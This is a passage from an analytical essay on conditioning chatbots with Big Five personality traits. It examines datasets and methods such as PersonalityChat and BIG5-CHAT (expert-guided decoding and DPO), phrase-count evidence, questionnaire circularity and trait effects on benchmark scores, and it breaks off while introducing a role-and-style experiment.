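Conscientiousness may be hard to perceive in a short conversation. In *Generate labeled training data using Prompt Programming and GPT-3*, Chen (2023) had 120 people chat with GPT-3 agents prompted with short trait descriptions, then trained classifiers to recognise the traits from single messages. One of the best classifiers matched human annotators' judgements 75% of the time for Agreeableness and 53% for Conscientiousness, which is close to guessing.

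Neuroticism reached 70% in the same test, so a single message can convey it. Chen's prompt described the neurotic agent as "anxious, depressed, angry, and insecure", while PersonalityChat's prompt to ChatGPT described the trait only as "high neuroticism" and included a request for natural small talk between strangers. I suspect the friendly setting weakened the trait in the data before BART was trained on it, but nobody has tested this with the setting held constant.

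The persona facts are another likely cause. Most labels were guessed from these facts, so the two often carry the same information. A small model given "I hate my job" can produce a gloomy reply without using the label "high Neuroticism", and the training loss does not favor the label over the facts. The randomly assigned labels reduce this overlap but do not remove it. The overlap also affects the evaluation, since a character's facts can make both agents in a pair seem neurotic. Lotfi and colleagues chose more neutral characters for the human test but still list the overlap as an unresolved limitation.

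In *Persona-based Dialogue Response Generation Using Personal Facts and Personality Traits*, Su, Yoshinaga and colleagues report an experiment suggesting that facts do compete with traits. They trained a small model on human-written dialogues from an extension of PersonaChat. A program estimated each speaker's traits, and the researchers wrote these out as sentences such as "I'm a bit extraverted." They then measured the correlation between the traits they specified and those the program detected in the model's replies.

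A model that received only facts reached a correlation of .39, presumably because the conversation itself already hints at the speaker's traits. Adding the trait sentences left the correlation between .38 and .39, depending on the wording. A model that received only the trait sentences reached between .41 and .42. The trait sentences therefore had almost no effect when combined with facts, and slightly more on their own.

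Choosing among several replies did work. The model generated five, a second model scored how well each fitted the traits, and the highest-scoring one became the answer. This raised the correlation to about .65. Part of that gain is circular because the scoring model had learned from the same estimated traits, but it does suggest that the model could produce suitable replies and that the trait sentences did little to make it do so.

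Su and colleagues' human test produced a different order of traits. Their judges found that replies matched the specified level of Conscientiousness in 65% of cases when it was high and 61% when it was low, the most even result of any trait. For Openness, the figures were 35% and 21%. The order may have reversed because Lotfi's annotators chose which of two whole dialogues showed more of a trait, while Su's judges decided whether single replies matched the specified level. A bland reply about tacos might pass as consistent with either level of Conscientiousness. PersonalityChat alone is not enough to conclude that small models learn Openness well and Conscientiousness badly.

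ChatGPT's uniform writing probably limited all five traits. In a separate experiment without trait labels, Lotfi and colleagues trained one 77-million-parameter model on the human dialogues in PersonaChat and another on the synthetic dialogues. They measured each model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it has to choose from at each step. Perplexity was 9.9 for the human dialogues and 3.5 for the synthetic ones. Such predictable text is easy to learn, and annotators preferred the replies of the model trained on it in 77% of comparisons, against 7% for the model trained on PersonaChat. But a trait label can change few words when the next word is nearly certain. Lotfi and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way could become boring over time. Mixing in the human dialogues did not help much, because the model still wrote mostly in the synthetic style.

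PersonalityChat tested only one label at a time, although its training dialogues carried one to three labels at once. If most labels move the agent along one scale of friendliness, then "high Extraversion, low Agreeableness" would push it in opposite directions, and it would probably reply much as it does by default instead of as the loud, quarrelsome character a developer wanted. A test with two labels would show whether the model had learned separate traits.

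Lotfi and colleagues call the expression of traits in their dialogues "still basic and rather superficial". Later datasets address some of the causes. ChatGPT wrote only one version of each PersonalityChat conversation, so the model was never trained on the same exchange with both a high and a low label. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) instead contains 100,000 short dialogues in high and low pairs that share a context. In *Beyond Discrete Personas* (2025), Pal, Das and Srihari replaced the lists of facts with journal entries, and report that models trained on the resulting dialogues captured personality traits 11% better on average.

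## Showing a trait without naming it

When Lotfi and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate the PersonalityChat dialogues, characters sometimes stated their trait labels outright, which is one form of superficiality. To prevent this, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that the labelled speaker "is NOT self-aware about these traits (so DO NOT directly talk about them)", although the replies should still hint at them.

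This is odd as a claim about psychology, since people often call themselves shy or tidy, as do some of the PersonaChat characters. It makes more sense as an instruction, because it leaves ChatGPT free to express a trait in any way except by stating it. The filter for leaked facts also caught the most explicit of these lines.

Lotfi and colleagues found that changes to the prompt made lines that state a trait much rarer but did not eliminate them. They gave no counts from before or after. They also reported no run without the instruction not to name traits, so its effect on the depth of trait expression is untested. To test this, researchers would need to generate dialogue for the same characters and labels with and without the instruction, remove every line that states a trait, and have readers judge the traits from what remains. A writer who may not name a trait might look for behavior that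 shows it, or might leave the trait out.

Human writers also overuse descriptions they are given. *RealPersonaChat* (Yamashita, Inoue and colleagues) collected 14,000 Japanese conversations in which people chatted as themselves instead of playing an invented character. Unlike existing collections, these conversations were not overloaded with persona information, and outside readers were more satisfied with them. That finding concerns persona facts, but trait labels probably lead to the same overuse.

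### What the labels did to the wording

The ban applied to ChatGPT, which wrote the training dialogues. To see what BART-large learned from them, Lotfi and colleagues counted words and short phrases in the 7,825 replies it generated with each label, and compared the counts with those from 7,825 replies without a label. They listed phrases whose count differed by more than about 20. These are some of the clearest:

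| Label | Phrase | Count without label | Count with label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High Neuroticism | "anxious" | 2 | 48 |
| High Neuroticism | "I'm doing alright" | 61 | 279 |
| High Neuroticism | "I'm doing well" | 266 | 12 |
| High Extraversion | "I'm doing great" | 10 | 231 |
| High Extraversion | "awesome" | 192 | 355 |
| High Openness | "open-minded" | 12 | 60 |
| High Conscientiousness | "organized" | 9 | 37 |
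| Low Agreeableness | "sounds boring" | 1 | 81 |
| Low Agreeableness | "I don't really care about that" | 0 | 33 |

Much of the change under high Neuroticism and high Extraversion is in the answer to "How are you?" Without a label, the agent usually replies that it is doing well. With high Neuroticism it replies that it is doing alright, and with high Extraversion that it is doing great. Mood is part of both traits, so the change is relevant, but it affects one stock line near the start of a chat.

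The rise in "anxious" is large as a ratio but small in absolute terms. Even if each of the 48 occurrences came from a different reply, the word would appear in 0.6% of replies. A user who received eight replies per conversation would see it in about one conversation in twenty.

Judging by the counts, the agents also seem to have named some traits despite the ban. "Organized" and "anxious" are on the list of defining adjectives that the paper reprints from personality psychology, and "open-minded" comes close to naming Openness. But a count doesn't show how an agent used a word. The agent that planned its meals around its medication, for instance, said in the same reply that it tried to "stay organized". The phrase "important to be open", which rose from 15 to 39 under high Openness, looks more like a declaration.

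The low labels produced less of this. None of the phrases listed for them names the trait, and "sounds boring" is itself disagreeable when the other speaker has just mentioned a hobby. This is probably the closest the model comes to showing a trait without naming it, and it may help explain why the annotators recognised Agreeableness most often.

### A shared scale of warmth

The averages for length, punctuation and sentiment did not show whether the model had learned five traits or one scale from curt to friendly. The phrase counts allow a finer check, because if the model had learned only one scale, it should favor the same phrases under every unfriendly label. In the table below, a dash means that the phrase is not on the published list for that label.

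| Phrase | No label | Low Openness | Low Conscientiousness | Low Agreeableness | High Neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "whatever" | 14 | 51 | 34 | 87 | – |
| "stuff" | 22 | 78 | 83 | 125 | – |
| "prefer" | 92 | 295 | – | 527 | – |
| "not" or "n't" | 1,764 | 2,632 | – | 2,728 | – |
| "not really into" | 133 | 398 | 280 | – | 206 |
| "I love" | 754 | 493 | – | 501 | – |
| "thanks for asking" | 369 | 213 | – | 96 | – |

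The low-Openness and low-Agreeableness agents behave in much the same way. Both say "whatever", state what they would prefer, use many more negations and say they love fewer things. The low-Openness agent also stops thanking people for asking how it is, which the definition of low Openness doesn't require.

But a single scale does not explain everything. The low-Conscientiousness agent sounds more casual than cold. It says "yeah" more often (703 times against 468) and "yes" less often (81 against 195). Low Agreeableness has the strongest effect on "whatever", "stuff" and "prefer", so a single scale would predict that it also has the strongest effect on "not really into". That phrase is missing from its list, perhaps partly because the low-Agreeableness agent says "not really my thing" instead, which rose from 5 to 71.

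The most likely interpretation is that the labels partly move the model along a single scale of warmth and also add a few habits specific to each trait. This is an inference from the published tables. Lotfi and colleagues could not have tested it with their annotators' votes, because the annotators voted only on the target trait.

Yamamoto and Komatani (2026), in *Personality Expression in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, asked raters about all five traits. They took ten-turn extracts from ten Japanese conversations and had GPT-4 rewrite the agent's side, with adjectives for a high or low trait in the prompt. The user's side stayed the same. A hundred crowdworkers each rated ten dialogues on a scale from 1 to 7. Subtracting the average rating under the low setting from the average under the high setting gives the following differences:

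| Trait changed in the prompt | Rated Extraversion | Rated Openness | Rated Agreeableness | Rated Conscientiousness | Rated Neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Openness | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Agreeableness | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | −1.9 |
| Neuroticism | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

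Changing Neuroticism had little effect on any rating. When the researchers changed any other trait, the ratings of the non-target traits also moved in the socially desirable direction. Perceived Agreeableness moved the most each time, even when the prompt changed Extraversion, Openness or Conscientiousness. If raters had judged only Openness when comparing the high-Openness and low-Openness dialogues, they would probably have picked the intended one, and the experiment would have looked like a success for Openness.

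Some of this overlap may come from the raters. People who find a speaker friendly may also assume that the speaker is reliable, whatever the text contains. Yamamoto and Komatani also analyzed 155 recorded conversations in which five observers rated each human participant. Three dimensions accounted for 86% of the variation in these ratings. Observers largely merged Extraversion with Openness (a correlation of .68), so part of that overlap reflects how people see one another.

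However, Extraversion and Agreeableness correlated at only .19 in those ratings of people, while the Extraversion setting changed GPT-4's perceived Agreeableness by 2.1 points. That change probably happened because GPT-4 wrote its introverts as unfriendly, not because of the raters' habits. The comparison is rough because the observers watched video and the crowdworkers read text. GPT-4 with a prompt is also a very different system from a fine-tuned BART, but the result makes a shared scale in PersonalityChat more plausible.

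Merging the traits into two pairs did not fully separate them either. When Yamamoto and Komatani treated Extraversion and Openness as one setting and Agreeableness and Conscientiousness as another, the Extraversion–Openness setting correlated almost as strongly with the other pair's rating (.43) as with its own (.47). The correlation with the other pair's rating fell to .09 when they turned the dialogues into speech and gave each setting its own audible cue. The high Extraversion–Openness agent made listening noises while the user spoke, and the high Agreeableness–Conscientiousness agent waited three seconds before replying. As in Mairesse and Walker's restaurant program, a designer chose an observable behavior for each trait instead of leaving a model to infer one from adjectives.

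### Looking for the trait in a sample dialogue

Lotfi and colleagues print only one complete training dialogue with its label, the low-Conscientiousness conversation about dogs and tacos. The labelled speaker has eight turns.

Besides the remarks about clumsiness and tacos, the model's replies include statements that it is "just hanging out" with its dog and is not really into sports. They also include sympathy for the other speaker over a broken arm, and questions about how the accident happened and about other pets.

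"Too clumsy" is the phrase that comes closest to showing low Conscientiousness, but clumsiness is a lack of physical coordination, and a careful person can be clumsy. The opposites of the adjectives the paper lists for Conscientiousness would be inefficient, disorganised, unreliable or irresponsible. The speaker also describes themselves with a quality close to the trait instead of doing something careless. The questions about the accident and pets suggest a fairly attentive listener.

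Only a relaxed way of talking remains, and the trained model seems to have picked that up. "Hanging out" and "not really into" both occur in this dialogue. In the replies of the model with the low-Conscientiousness label, "hang out" rose from 22 to 46 and "not really into" from 133 to 280. One dialogue cannot establish where the model learned these phrases, but one would expect this match if many of the training dialogues represented low Conscientiousness as a casual tone.

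ChatGPT could have written the dialogue differently and still kept it small talk. The character has three sisters, a fact the dialogue never uses. It could have opened with, "Just hanging out with my dog. I was meant to pick my sister up an hour ago, so she's probably walking." This stays within the two-sentence limit, suits a chat between strangers, and shows carelessness without naming it.

### Why so little of the trait shows

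Small talk is still a poor setting for showing Conscientiousness, because the trait can appear only in stories the writer has to invent about the rest of the speaker's life. Pal and colleagues argue that fixed lists of persona facts lead to repetitive and shallow conversations. They used journal entries instead, which give the writer model more material because an entry can describe what someone did and how they felt about it. They also removed the last turn of each generated dialogue, since it was often little more than a goodbye. They report an improvement in capturing traits, but they measured it with an automated test, which does not show that readers found the traits easier to see.

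Even in scripted drama, a single scene often gives no clear evidence of a trait. In *Revealing Personality Traits*, Sun, Zhao and Jin (2024) studied 1,924 dialogues by 72 characters from Chinese television series. GPT-4 first labelled each dialogue as high, low or uncertain on each trait, and psychology students corrected the labels. A relatively large share of the labels were "uncertain". When other students judged each character's traits as a whole, they cited an average of about 12 out of 27 dialogues per character as evidence.

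Those dialogues averaged 17 utterances, about the same as in PersonalityChat. Television characters also tend to have distinct personalities, and Sun and colleagues had already removed the dialogues that gave no evidence of any trait. Given their result, it is unsurprising that one polite chat between strangers reveals little. The result also suggests that evaluations of trait labels should use several conversations with the same agent, because a tendency may only show when it recurs.

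The two-sentence limit rules out long anecdotes, but it still allowed details like the sister waiting to be picked up. It may have weakened Extraversion more, since talking at length is part of that trait.

ChatGPT's friendly default manner, which its alignment training encourages, better explains the results for the high labels, and the phrase counts support this. BART-large's replies without a label already contained "great" 827 times and "thanks for asking" 369 times. With high Agreeableness, "have a great day" rose from 79 to 125, and only three other phrases in the published list became more common. With low Agreeableness, "great" fell to 419. But a friendly default does not explain why low Conscientiousness came out so weakly. That label left ChatGPT plenty of room to depart from its default, but mainly the tone changed.

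Noise in the labels is a weak explanation. ChatGPT rated a car salesman as probably low in Conscientiousness because the salesman's wife "spends all my money". But the label was in the prompt when ChatGPT wrote the dialogue, so it could have written a careless salesman whether or not the guess was fair. A bad guess makes a character less coherent. Training suffers when a dialogue does not express its label, as with the taco lover, and more accurate guesses would not prevent that.

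Human personality traits are also hard to detect in chat. *Development of a chat dialog system with personality* (Iwashita, 2024) describes a Japanese collection in which volunteers filled in a Big Five questionnaire and chatted with a chatbot for half an hour. They talked to it as if to a new classmate, then about something they liked, and then about primary school. Other people read the conversations of 63 volunteers and judged their personalities, but these judgments did not correlate with the volunteers' own scores. With 63 people, a correlation below about .25 would be hard to distinguish from zero, so a link may exist, but it would be too weak for a reader to rely on.

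Readers' impressions did depend on the wording. Nakamura and Sugimoto (2022) studied the same collection in *Analysis of Relationship between Personality Traits and Utterance Characteristics* and found that features of the volunteers' utterances correlated more strongly with the traits readers inferred than with those from the questionnaire. In a later analysis, Sugimoto and co-workers described the correlations with questionnaire traits as weak and many of those with readers' impressions as moderate.

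This makes the taco dialogue somewhat easier to defend as realistic, since a real stranger with low Conscientiousness might talk in much the same way. But a developer who writes "low Conscientiousness" for a game character usually wants players to notice it, and for that purpose the readers' impressions are the better guide.

Those impressions also overlapped. Iwashita reports that readers found volunteers both more agreeable and more conscientious when they asked fewer questions, made fewer requests, and used fewer pronouns and angry words. Such cues may not carry over to other settings, because quizzing a chatbot about a cartoon character probably makes a different impression from asking a new acquaintance about their dog. In PersonalityChat, the high-Agreeableness label produced more question marks than the low one, while the Japanese readers took questions as a sign of low Agreeableness.

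Sugimoto, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the Relationship between Utterance Features and Personality Impressions*, used the collection to train a model that generates replies. Iwashita describes a version whose training labels were readers' impressions instead of questionnaire scores. It answered 100 chatbot remarks at high and low settings for each of Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, social skill and shyness, and three people rated the 800 replies. The raters perceived the intended differences in social skill and shyness. The differences in Agreeableness and Conscientiousness were in the intended direction but too small to rule out chance. The raters saw each reply with only the remark before it, so the model had even less opportunity to show Conscientiousness than in the eight-turn conversation about dogs and tacos.

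## BIG5-CHAT: labels grounded in what people wrote

ChatGPT both guessed the traits and wrote the dialogues for PersonalityChat, so a model trained on them learns ChatGPT's portrayal of an anxious or careless person. Li, Liu and colleagues wanted to base the labels on people's own writing. *BIG5-CHAT*, presented in Vienna in July 2025, describes 100,000 replies that a large model wrote while smaller models, trained on social media posts, steered it towards a trait. FATE-5 later used the same replies as training data for graded traits.

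Li and colleagues have two main objections to prompting. A typical prompt for Extraversion is "You are the life of the party", which they consider meaningless for a language model because it does not go to parties. The sentence is also nearly identical to a questionnaire item. If a researcher then tests the model with that questionnaire, a high score may only show that the model can repeat its prompt.

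The objection about reused wording is the stronger of the two. A model can infer how someone who enjoys parties might talk, because its training data includes plenty of text by and about such people. But that training doesn't make a test valid when the prompt contains the answers.

### Facebook posts and their trait scores

Li and colleagues started with PsychGenerator, which they describe as a collection of 846,304 Facebook posts paired with the writers' Big Five scores. For each trait, they labelled the highest-scoring third of the posts "high" and the lowest-scoring third "low", and left out the middle. They then fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3 8B, one for each trait. Each copy received a trait, a level and the first five words of a post, and learned to write the rest. For example, one post begins "who's got time to eat?" and continues with a plan to have a can of frosting.

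The project depends on the scores being facts about people, so their source matters. Li and colleagues cite *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) for the collection, but *PsychAdapter* describes blog posts and tweets, not Facebook posts. Its labels came from a separate program that estimated the traits of each text from the topics of its words, not from the writers' questionnaire answers.

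The two descriptions do not match, but one result suggests that the Facebook scores have the same origin. To check their data, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the scores from single posts, and it was right 93.8% of the time. People's actual personalities are much harder to infer from Facebook. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated users' traits from their status updates, and the estimates correlated with self-reports at .29. A correlation of that size would put only about 60% of people on the correct side of the average. The classifier's accuracy from a sentence or two is hard to explain unless a program had computed the scores from the words.

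A classifier trained on 2,468 student essays to predict their writers' scores on a personality questionnaire reached only 50% to 60% accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this to the essays being long and introspective. The low accuracy would also be expected if questionnaire scores are hard to predict from text and the Facebook scores are not.

Scores estimated from words can still be useful. Vu and colleagues trained a text generator on such scores, and two personality psychologists, judging five texts at a time, sorted its output into low, neutral and high with 87.3% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing. But much of what they recognised was probably subject matter, since the samples for high Extraversion are about parties and drinking and those for low Extraversion are about computers and books. It is not obvious how much of this carries over to dialogue, because someone answering a friend's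 question has much less choice of topic than someone writing a post.

### Adding an expert's scores to a larger model's

On their own, the five fine-tuned models write fragments such as "rusted root at the lilac festival", which would make poor conversation. Li and colleagues therefore used them as "experts" to influence Llama 3 70B, a larger model that had not seen the posts. At every step, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The researchers added the two models' scores together:

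$$z^{\text{combined}} = z^{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z^{\text{expert}}$$

BIG5-CHAT set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and always took the token with the highest total score. The large model keeps the reply fluent and relevant, while the expert raises the scores of words that fit the trait.

The original version of this method works differently. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, also subtract the scores of an "anti-expert", a model trained on text with the opposite quality:

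$$z^{\text{combined}} = z^{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{expert}} - z^{\text{anti-expert}})$$

The subtraction cancels what the two small models have in common. The high- and low-Agreeableness experts have both learned to write like Facebook users, so the difference between them is mostly the trait. Suppose the large model scores "Thanks" 3 points above "Save" as the first word of a reply. The low-Agreeableness expert scores "Thanks" 1 point below "Save", and the high-Agreeableness expert scores it 3 points above. With a weight of 0.5, adding the low expert reduces the lead of "Thanks" from 3 points to 2.5, and subtracting the high expert then reduces it to 1. Liu and colleagues also used larger weights, 2 to remove toxic language and 3.2 to change the sentiment of a text.

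Li and colleagues' description of their formula doesn't match the formula they print. They say they add the scaled difference between the expert's scores and the base model's. At a scale of 0.5, that would give the two models equal weight, but the printed formula gives the base model twice the weight of the expert. Neither version includes an anti-expert, so the trait signal in the data is probably weaker than the original method could have made it.

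The situations came from SODA, a collection of everyday dialogues written by GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues sampled 10,000 of them, kept one speaker's line from each, and generated ten replies to it, one each for the high and low levels of the five traits. People wrote neither the situations nor the replies, so human writing affects the data only through the experts' scores.

### Ten replies to the same question

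In the example that Li and colleagues print, Sharif has helped Karis out of a tough spot and asks whether Karis feels better. This is what distinguishes the ten replies:

| Trait | Reply with the high label | Reply with the low label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | has a new idea for an art project | "I just needed a little help, that's all" |
| Conscientiousness | wants to review what happened and avoid a repeat | wants to forget it and get a drink |
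| Extraversion | wants to celebrate with a drink | feels "drained" and wants to rest alone |
| Agreeableness | praises Sharif's kindness at length | "Save it, Sharif. I don't need your sympathy or your help." |
| Neuroticism | is still anxious that something else will go wrong | suggests catching up over coffee |

The replies are more alike than they look in the table. Nine of the ten speakers thank Sharif, and only the one with low Agreeableness refuses to. Seven replies begin with "Thanks, Sharif", and five contain "feeling much better now". The low-Openness reply ends by suggesting to "move on and forget about it", and the low-Conscientiousness reply makes the same suggestion with the two verbs swapped.

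Even so, the speaker in the high-Conscientiousness reply proposes to go over what went wrong, as an organised person might, without claiming to be organised. The PersonalityChat examples rarely showed a trait through behaviour like this. The paired design makes the trait easy to see, because the careless Karis makes no such proposal.

Li and colleagues report that the large model writes the first five words of a text before the expert has any influence, which may explain the uniform openings. If they generated the example dialogue this way, the large model wrote "Save it, Sharif. I don't" by itself, and it probably wouldn't have done so without the label in its prompt. The most striking line in the example may therefore come more from the prompt than from the Facebook posts used to train the expert.

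Across the whole dataset, the labels changed the vocabulary. Words for negative emotions are almost three times as common with high Neuroticism as with low. Words for positive emotions, which psychologists associate with extraverts, are only about 5% more common with high Extraversion than with low. Words for eating and drinking are more than twice as common with low Conscientiousness as with high, so the drink offered to Sharif seems to be part of a pattern. Reply length changes little, averaging 57 tokens with high Extraversion and 51 with low.

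Some replies are caricatures, a fault Li and colleagues find with prompting. When a parcel is dropped, a speaker with high Neuroticism cries "Oh no, oh no, oh no! This is a disaster!" When a friend offers snacks at the zoo, a speaker with low Agreeableness objects to being treated as a "charity case" and suspects a hidden motive. Li and colleagues list these as cases where an extreme trait led the model to invent dangers and bad intentions.

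### How well the experts expressed the traits

Li and colleagues tested the experts by having them complete 1,000 posts and using the classifier to check whether each post showed the intended level. They compared the experts with GPT-4o-mini, which received the label in a prompt. In one version, GPT-4o-mini continued from the same five words as the expert. In another, it wrote a whole post on a given topic.

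| Trait | Expert | GPT-4o-mini, continuing from five words | GPT-4o-mini, writing the whole post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 82.5% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| Conscientiousness | 80.0% | 59.5% | 78.0% |
| Extraversion | 80.0% | 56.0% | 80.0% |
| Agreeableness | 81.0% | 57.0% | 85.5% |
| Neuroticism | 78.5% | 59.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 80.4% | 59.2% | 78.5% |

The paper's main text reports only the comparison with a given five-word opening, where the expert leads by 21 points. When GPT-4o-mini writes its own opening, the lead shrinks to 2 points, and the expert keeps a large advantage only on Openness. The expert was also trained on the same scores as the classifier, which gave it an advantage in reproducing whatever features the classifier detects. All of these texts were posts, so the 80.4% is weak evidence about the dialogues.

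Two graduate students who knew the Big Five compared 200 pairs of posts. They found the expert's post more expressive of the intended trait in 66.5% of cases and GPT-4o-mini's whole post more expressive in 14.3%, with the rest tied. The classifier had rated the two kinds of post almost equal.

The students also judged 200 replies from BIG5-CHAT against replies that Llama 3 70B wrote with only a label in its prompt. This comparison is the best evidence that the method improves on prompting, because it uses dialogue and the same large model wrote both sets of replies.

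| Question | BIG5-CHAT better | Tie | Prompted reply better | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which reply better shows the intended trait level? | 50.3% | 39.8% | 10.0% | .50 |
| Which reply is more realistic? | 47.8% | 42.3% | 10.0% | .55 |

Excluding ties, the students preferred BIG5-CHAT about five times out of six on both questions. However, they knew which trait to look for and did not have to identify it from the reply. Li and colleagues did not report the votes by trait, so a few obvious cases like "Save it, Sharif" could account for much of the result.

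### Training on the pairs

Li and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the replies in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, as in PersonalityChat, which does not directly reward the model for making its replies differ between high and low trait levels.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does reward this. For each situation and label, the model sees the matching reply $r^+$ and the reply written for the opposite level, $r^-$. Training lowers the loss

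$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(r^+)}{p_0(r^+)} - \log\frac{p(r^-)}{p_0(r^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, $p_0$ is the probability before training, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the matching reply gains probability relative to the opposite one. Words that both replies share, such as "Thanks, Sharif", contribute little, so the training concentrates on what separates them. The constant $\beta$, here 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

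The model still received the trait and level in its prompt after either kind of training, so the experiment compares a label alone with a label plus training.

### What the questionnaires can show

Li and colleagues report that training outperformed prompting on two Big Five questionnaires, one with 44 items and one with 120. The table gives the average scores for Llama 3 70B on a scale from 1 to 5, where a perfect result is 5 for the high labels and 1 for the low ones.

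| Method | 44 items, high | 44 items, low | 120 items, high | 120 items, low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label in the prompt | 5.0 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Ten sample replies in the prompt | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| List of adjectives in the prompt | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 5.0 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

For high labels, training made no difference, because scores with the prompt alone were already at the top of the scale. For low labels, training improved the score by 0.2 or 0.3 points. With the smaller Llama 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning scored about the same as the label alone, while DPO did better on some scores and worse on others.

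Prompting with a list of adjectives did at least as well as training. Li and colleagues reasonably set this result aside because several of the adjectives also appear in the questionnaires, which is the circularity they object to. But GPT-4o-mini, prompted with only the plain label, scored 5.0 and 1.3 on the shorter questionnaire, the same as the fine-tuned Llama. This comparison leaves very little of training's claimed advantage over prompting.

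Supervised fine-tuning did reproduce the human correlations between traits somewhat better than prompting, though still only in self-reports. Li and colleagues measured the mismatch between the correlations in people and those in the models' answers on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 10 (the worst). It was 2.10 for prompting, 1.55 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.06 for DPO.

The row for ten sample replies is the most informative about dialogue. The prompt used replies from BIG5-CHAT to show how a person with the trait talks, but did not name the trait. It moved the questionnaire scores much less than the bare label did. The fine-tuned model scored almost the same with this prompt (4.2 and 2.1 on the shorter test), which suggests that its extreme answers still depended on the prompt naming the trait. A model can evidently rate itself 5 out of 5 for a trait based on the word's meaning,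 whether or not it can talk that way.

Only one test covered the trained models' conversation. In an appendix, Li and colleagues had the models reply to SODA situations that were not in the training data, and scored the replies with the classifier. DPO expressed the traits significantly better than prompting, but supervised fine-tuning, which had come closest to human correlations on the questionnaire, did only about as well as prompting. DPO's advantage relies on a classifier trained on Facebook posts, and no person rated the replies.

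### High Neuroticism and lower test scores

Li and colleagues also gave the models standard reasoning tests. Among the Llama 3 70B models, those with high Conscientiousness, high Agreeableness, low Extraversion or low Neuroticism generally did better than their opposites. The researchers see a parallel with studies that link anxiety in people to poorer performance on mental tasks. If that parallel were right, a trait label would affect much more than a model's tone.

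Neuroticism had the largest effect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the DPO model solved 15.2% with high Neuroticism and 91.0% with low Neuroticism. Prompting alone produced nearly as large a gap, with scores of 26.0% and 89.4%. The gap was much smaller with supervised fine-tuning, where the scores were 76.0% and 87.3%.

The smaller model shows the opposite pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after DPO on GSM8K, MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics), TruthfulQA (whether models repeat common misconceptions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

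| Test | 70B, no label | 70B, high Neuroticism | 70B, low Neuroticism | 8B, no label | 8B, high Neuroticism | 8B, low Neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 80.6 | 15.2 | 91.0 | 64.7 | 71.9 | 3.0 |
| MathQA | 39.0 | 28.9 | 34.0 | 27.9 | 29.7 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 53.5 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 27.0 | 20.1 | 44.6 | 51.8 | 47.7 | 23.7 |

In the 8B model, the calm version fails at mathematics and the anxious one does better than the original. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not match the findings on people. For anxiety to explain the results, it would have to hurt performance in one model and help it in another from the same family.

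Many of the low scores probably come from answers in the wrong form. GSM8K counts an answer only if it matches the correct one exactly, and an agent that writes anxiously or chattily about the problem may never state a number in the expected way. On MathQA, where the model only picks an option, the 70B gap is 5 points, compared with 76 on GSM8K. CommonsenseQA has a similar problem even without a label. The 70B model scored 27.0 on it, far below the 8B model's 51.8, and supervised fine-tuning raised the score to between 66 and 79 for every trait. Training on short social replies is very unlikely to have taught the model enough about the world to explain that gain.

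The same pattern is clearer in programming tests on the 8B model. After DPO, the versions with high Neuroticism and with low Extraversion solved none of the problems in HumanEval, where the original model solved 60.4%. On MBPP, they solved 52.0% and 51.4% respectively, close to the original's 54.6%. The models could still program, but something about their output made it unusable on HumanEval. Li and colleagues do not print the failed answers, so we don't know exactly what went wrong.

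Conscientiousness is more likely to have changed the models' behavior, because its effect went the same way in both. After DPO, the 70B model scored 64.6% on TruthfulQA with high Conscientiousness and 38.5% with low, while the 8B model scored 55.0% and 39.0%. Without a label, the 70B model scored 58.6% and the 8B model 53.5%, so most of the difference came from the low label making answers worse. A model playing a careless person seems to choose false answers more often, which affects what it tells users as well as how it sounds.

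## When the role and the speaking style outweigh the trait

Developers building a shop assistant or a tutor rarely give it only a trait label. The prompt usually also assigns a job and often a speaking style, and a reader may mistake either for personality. PersonalityChat and BIG5-CHAT varied only the trait, so they could not show how much a label matters when other instructions also affect the agent's behavior. Nagao and colleagues measured this in an experiment published in May 2026.

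### Fifty-four versions of one agent

In each dialogue, two copies of GPT-5.2 talked for ten turns, with at most 40 words per reply. One copy was the agent under test, and the other received only a role. The researchers built the tested agent's prompt from three parts:

| Part of the prompt | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Trait | none, or adjectives for the high pole of one Big Five trait |
| Role | chat partner, salesperson in an electronics shop, or customer in that shop |
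| Style | none, "as emotional as possible", or "as rational as possible" |

For high Conscientiousness, the adjectives were "efficient, organized, planful, reliable, responsible, and thorough". Six trait conditions, three roles and three styles make 54 combinations. The experiment produced 20 dialogues for each combination in both English and Japanese, or 1,080 per language.

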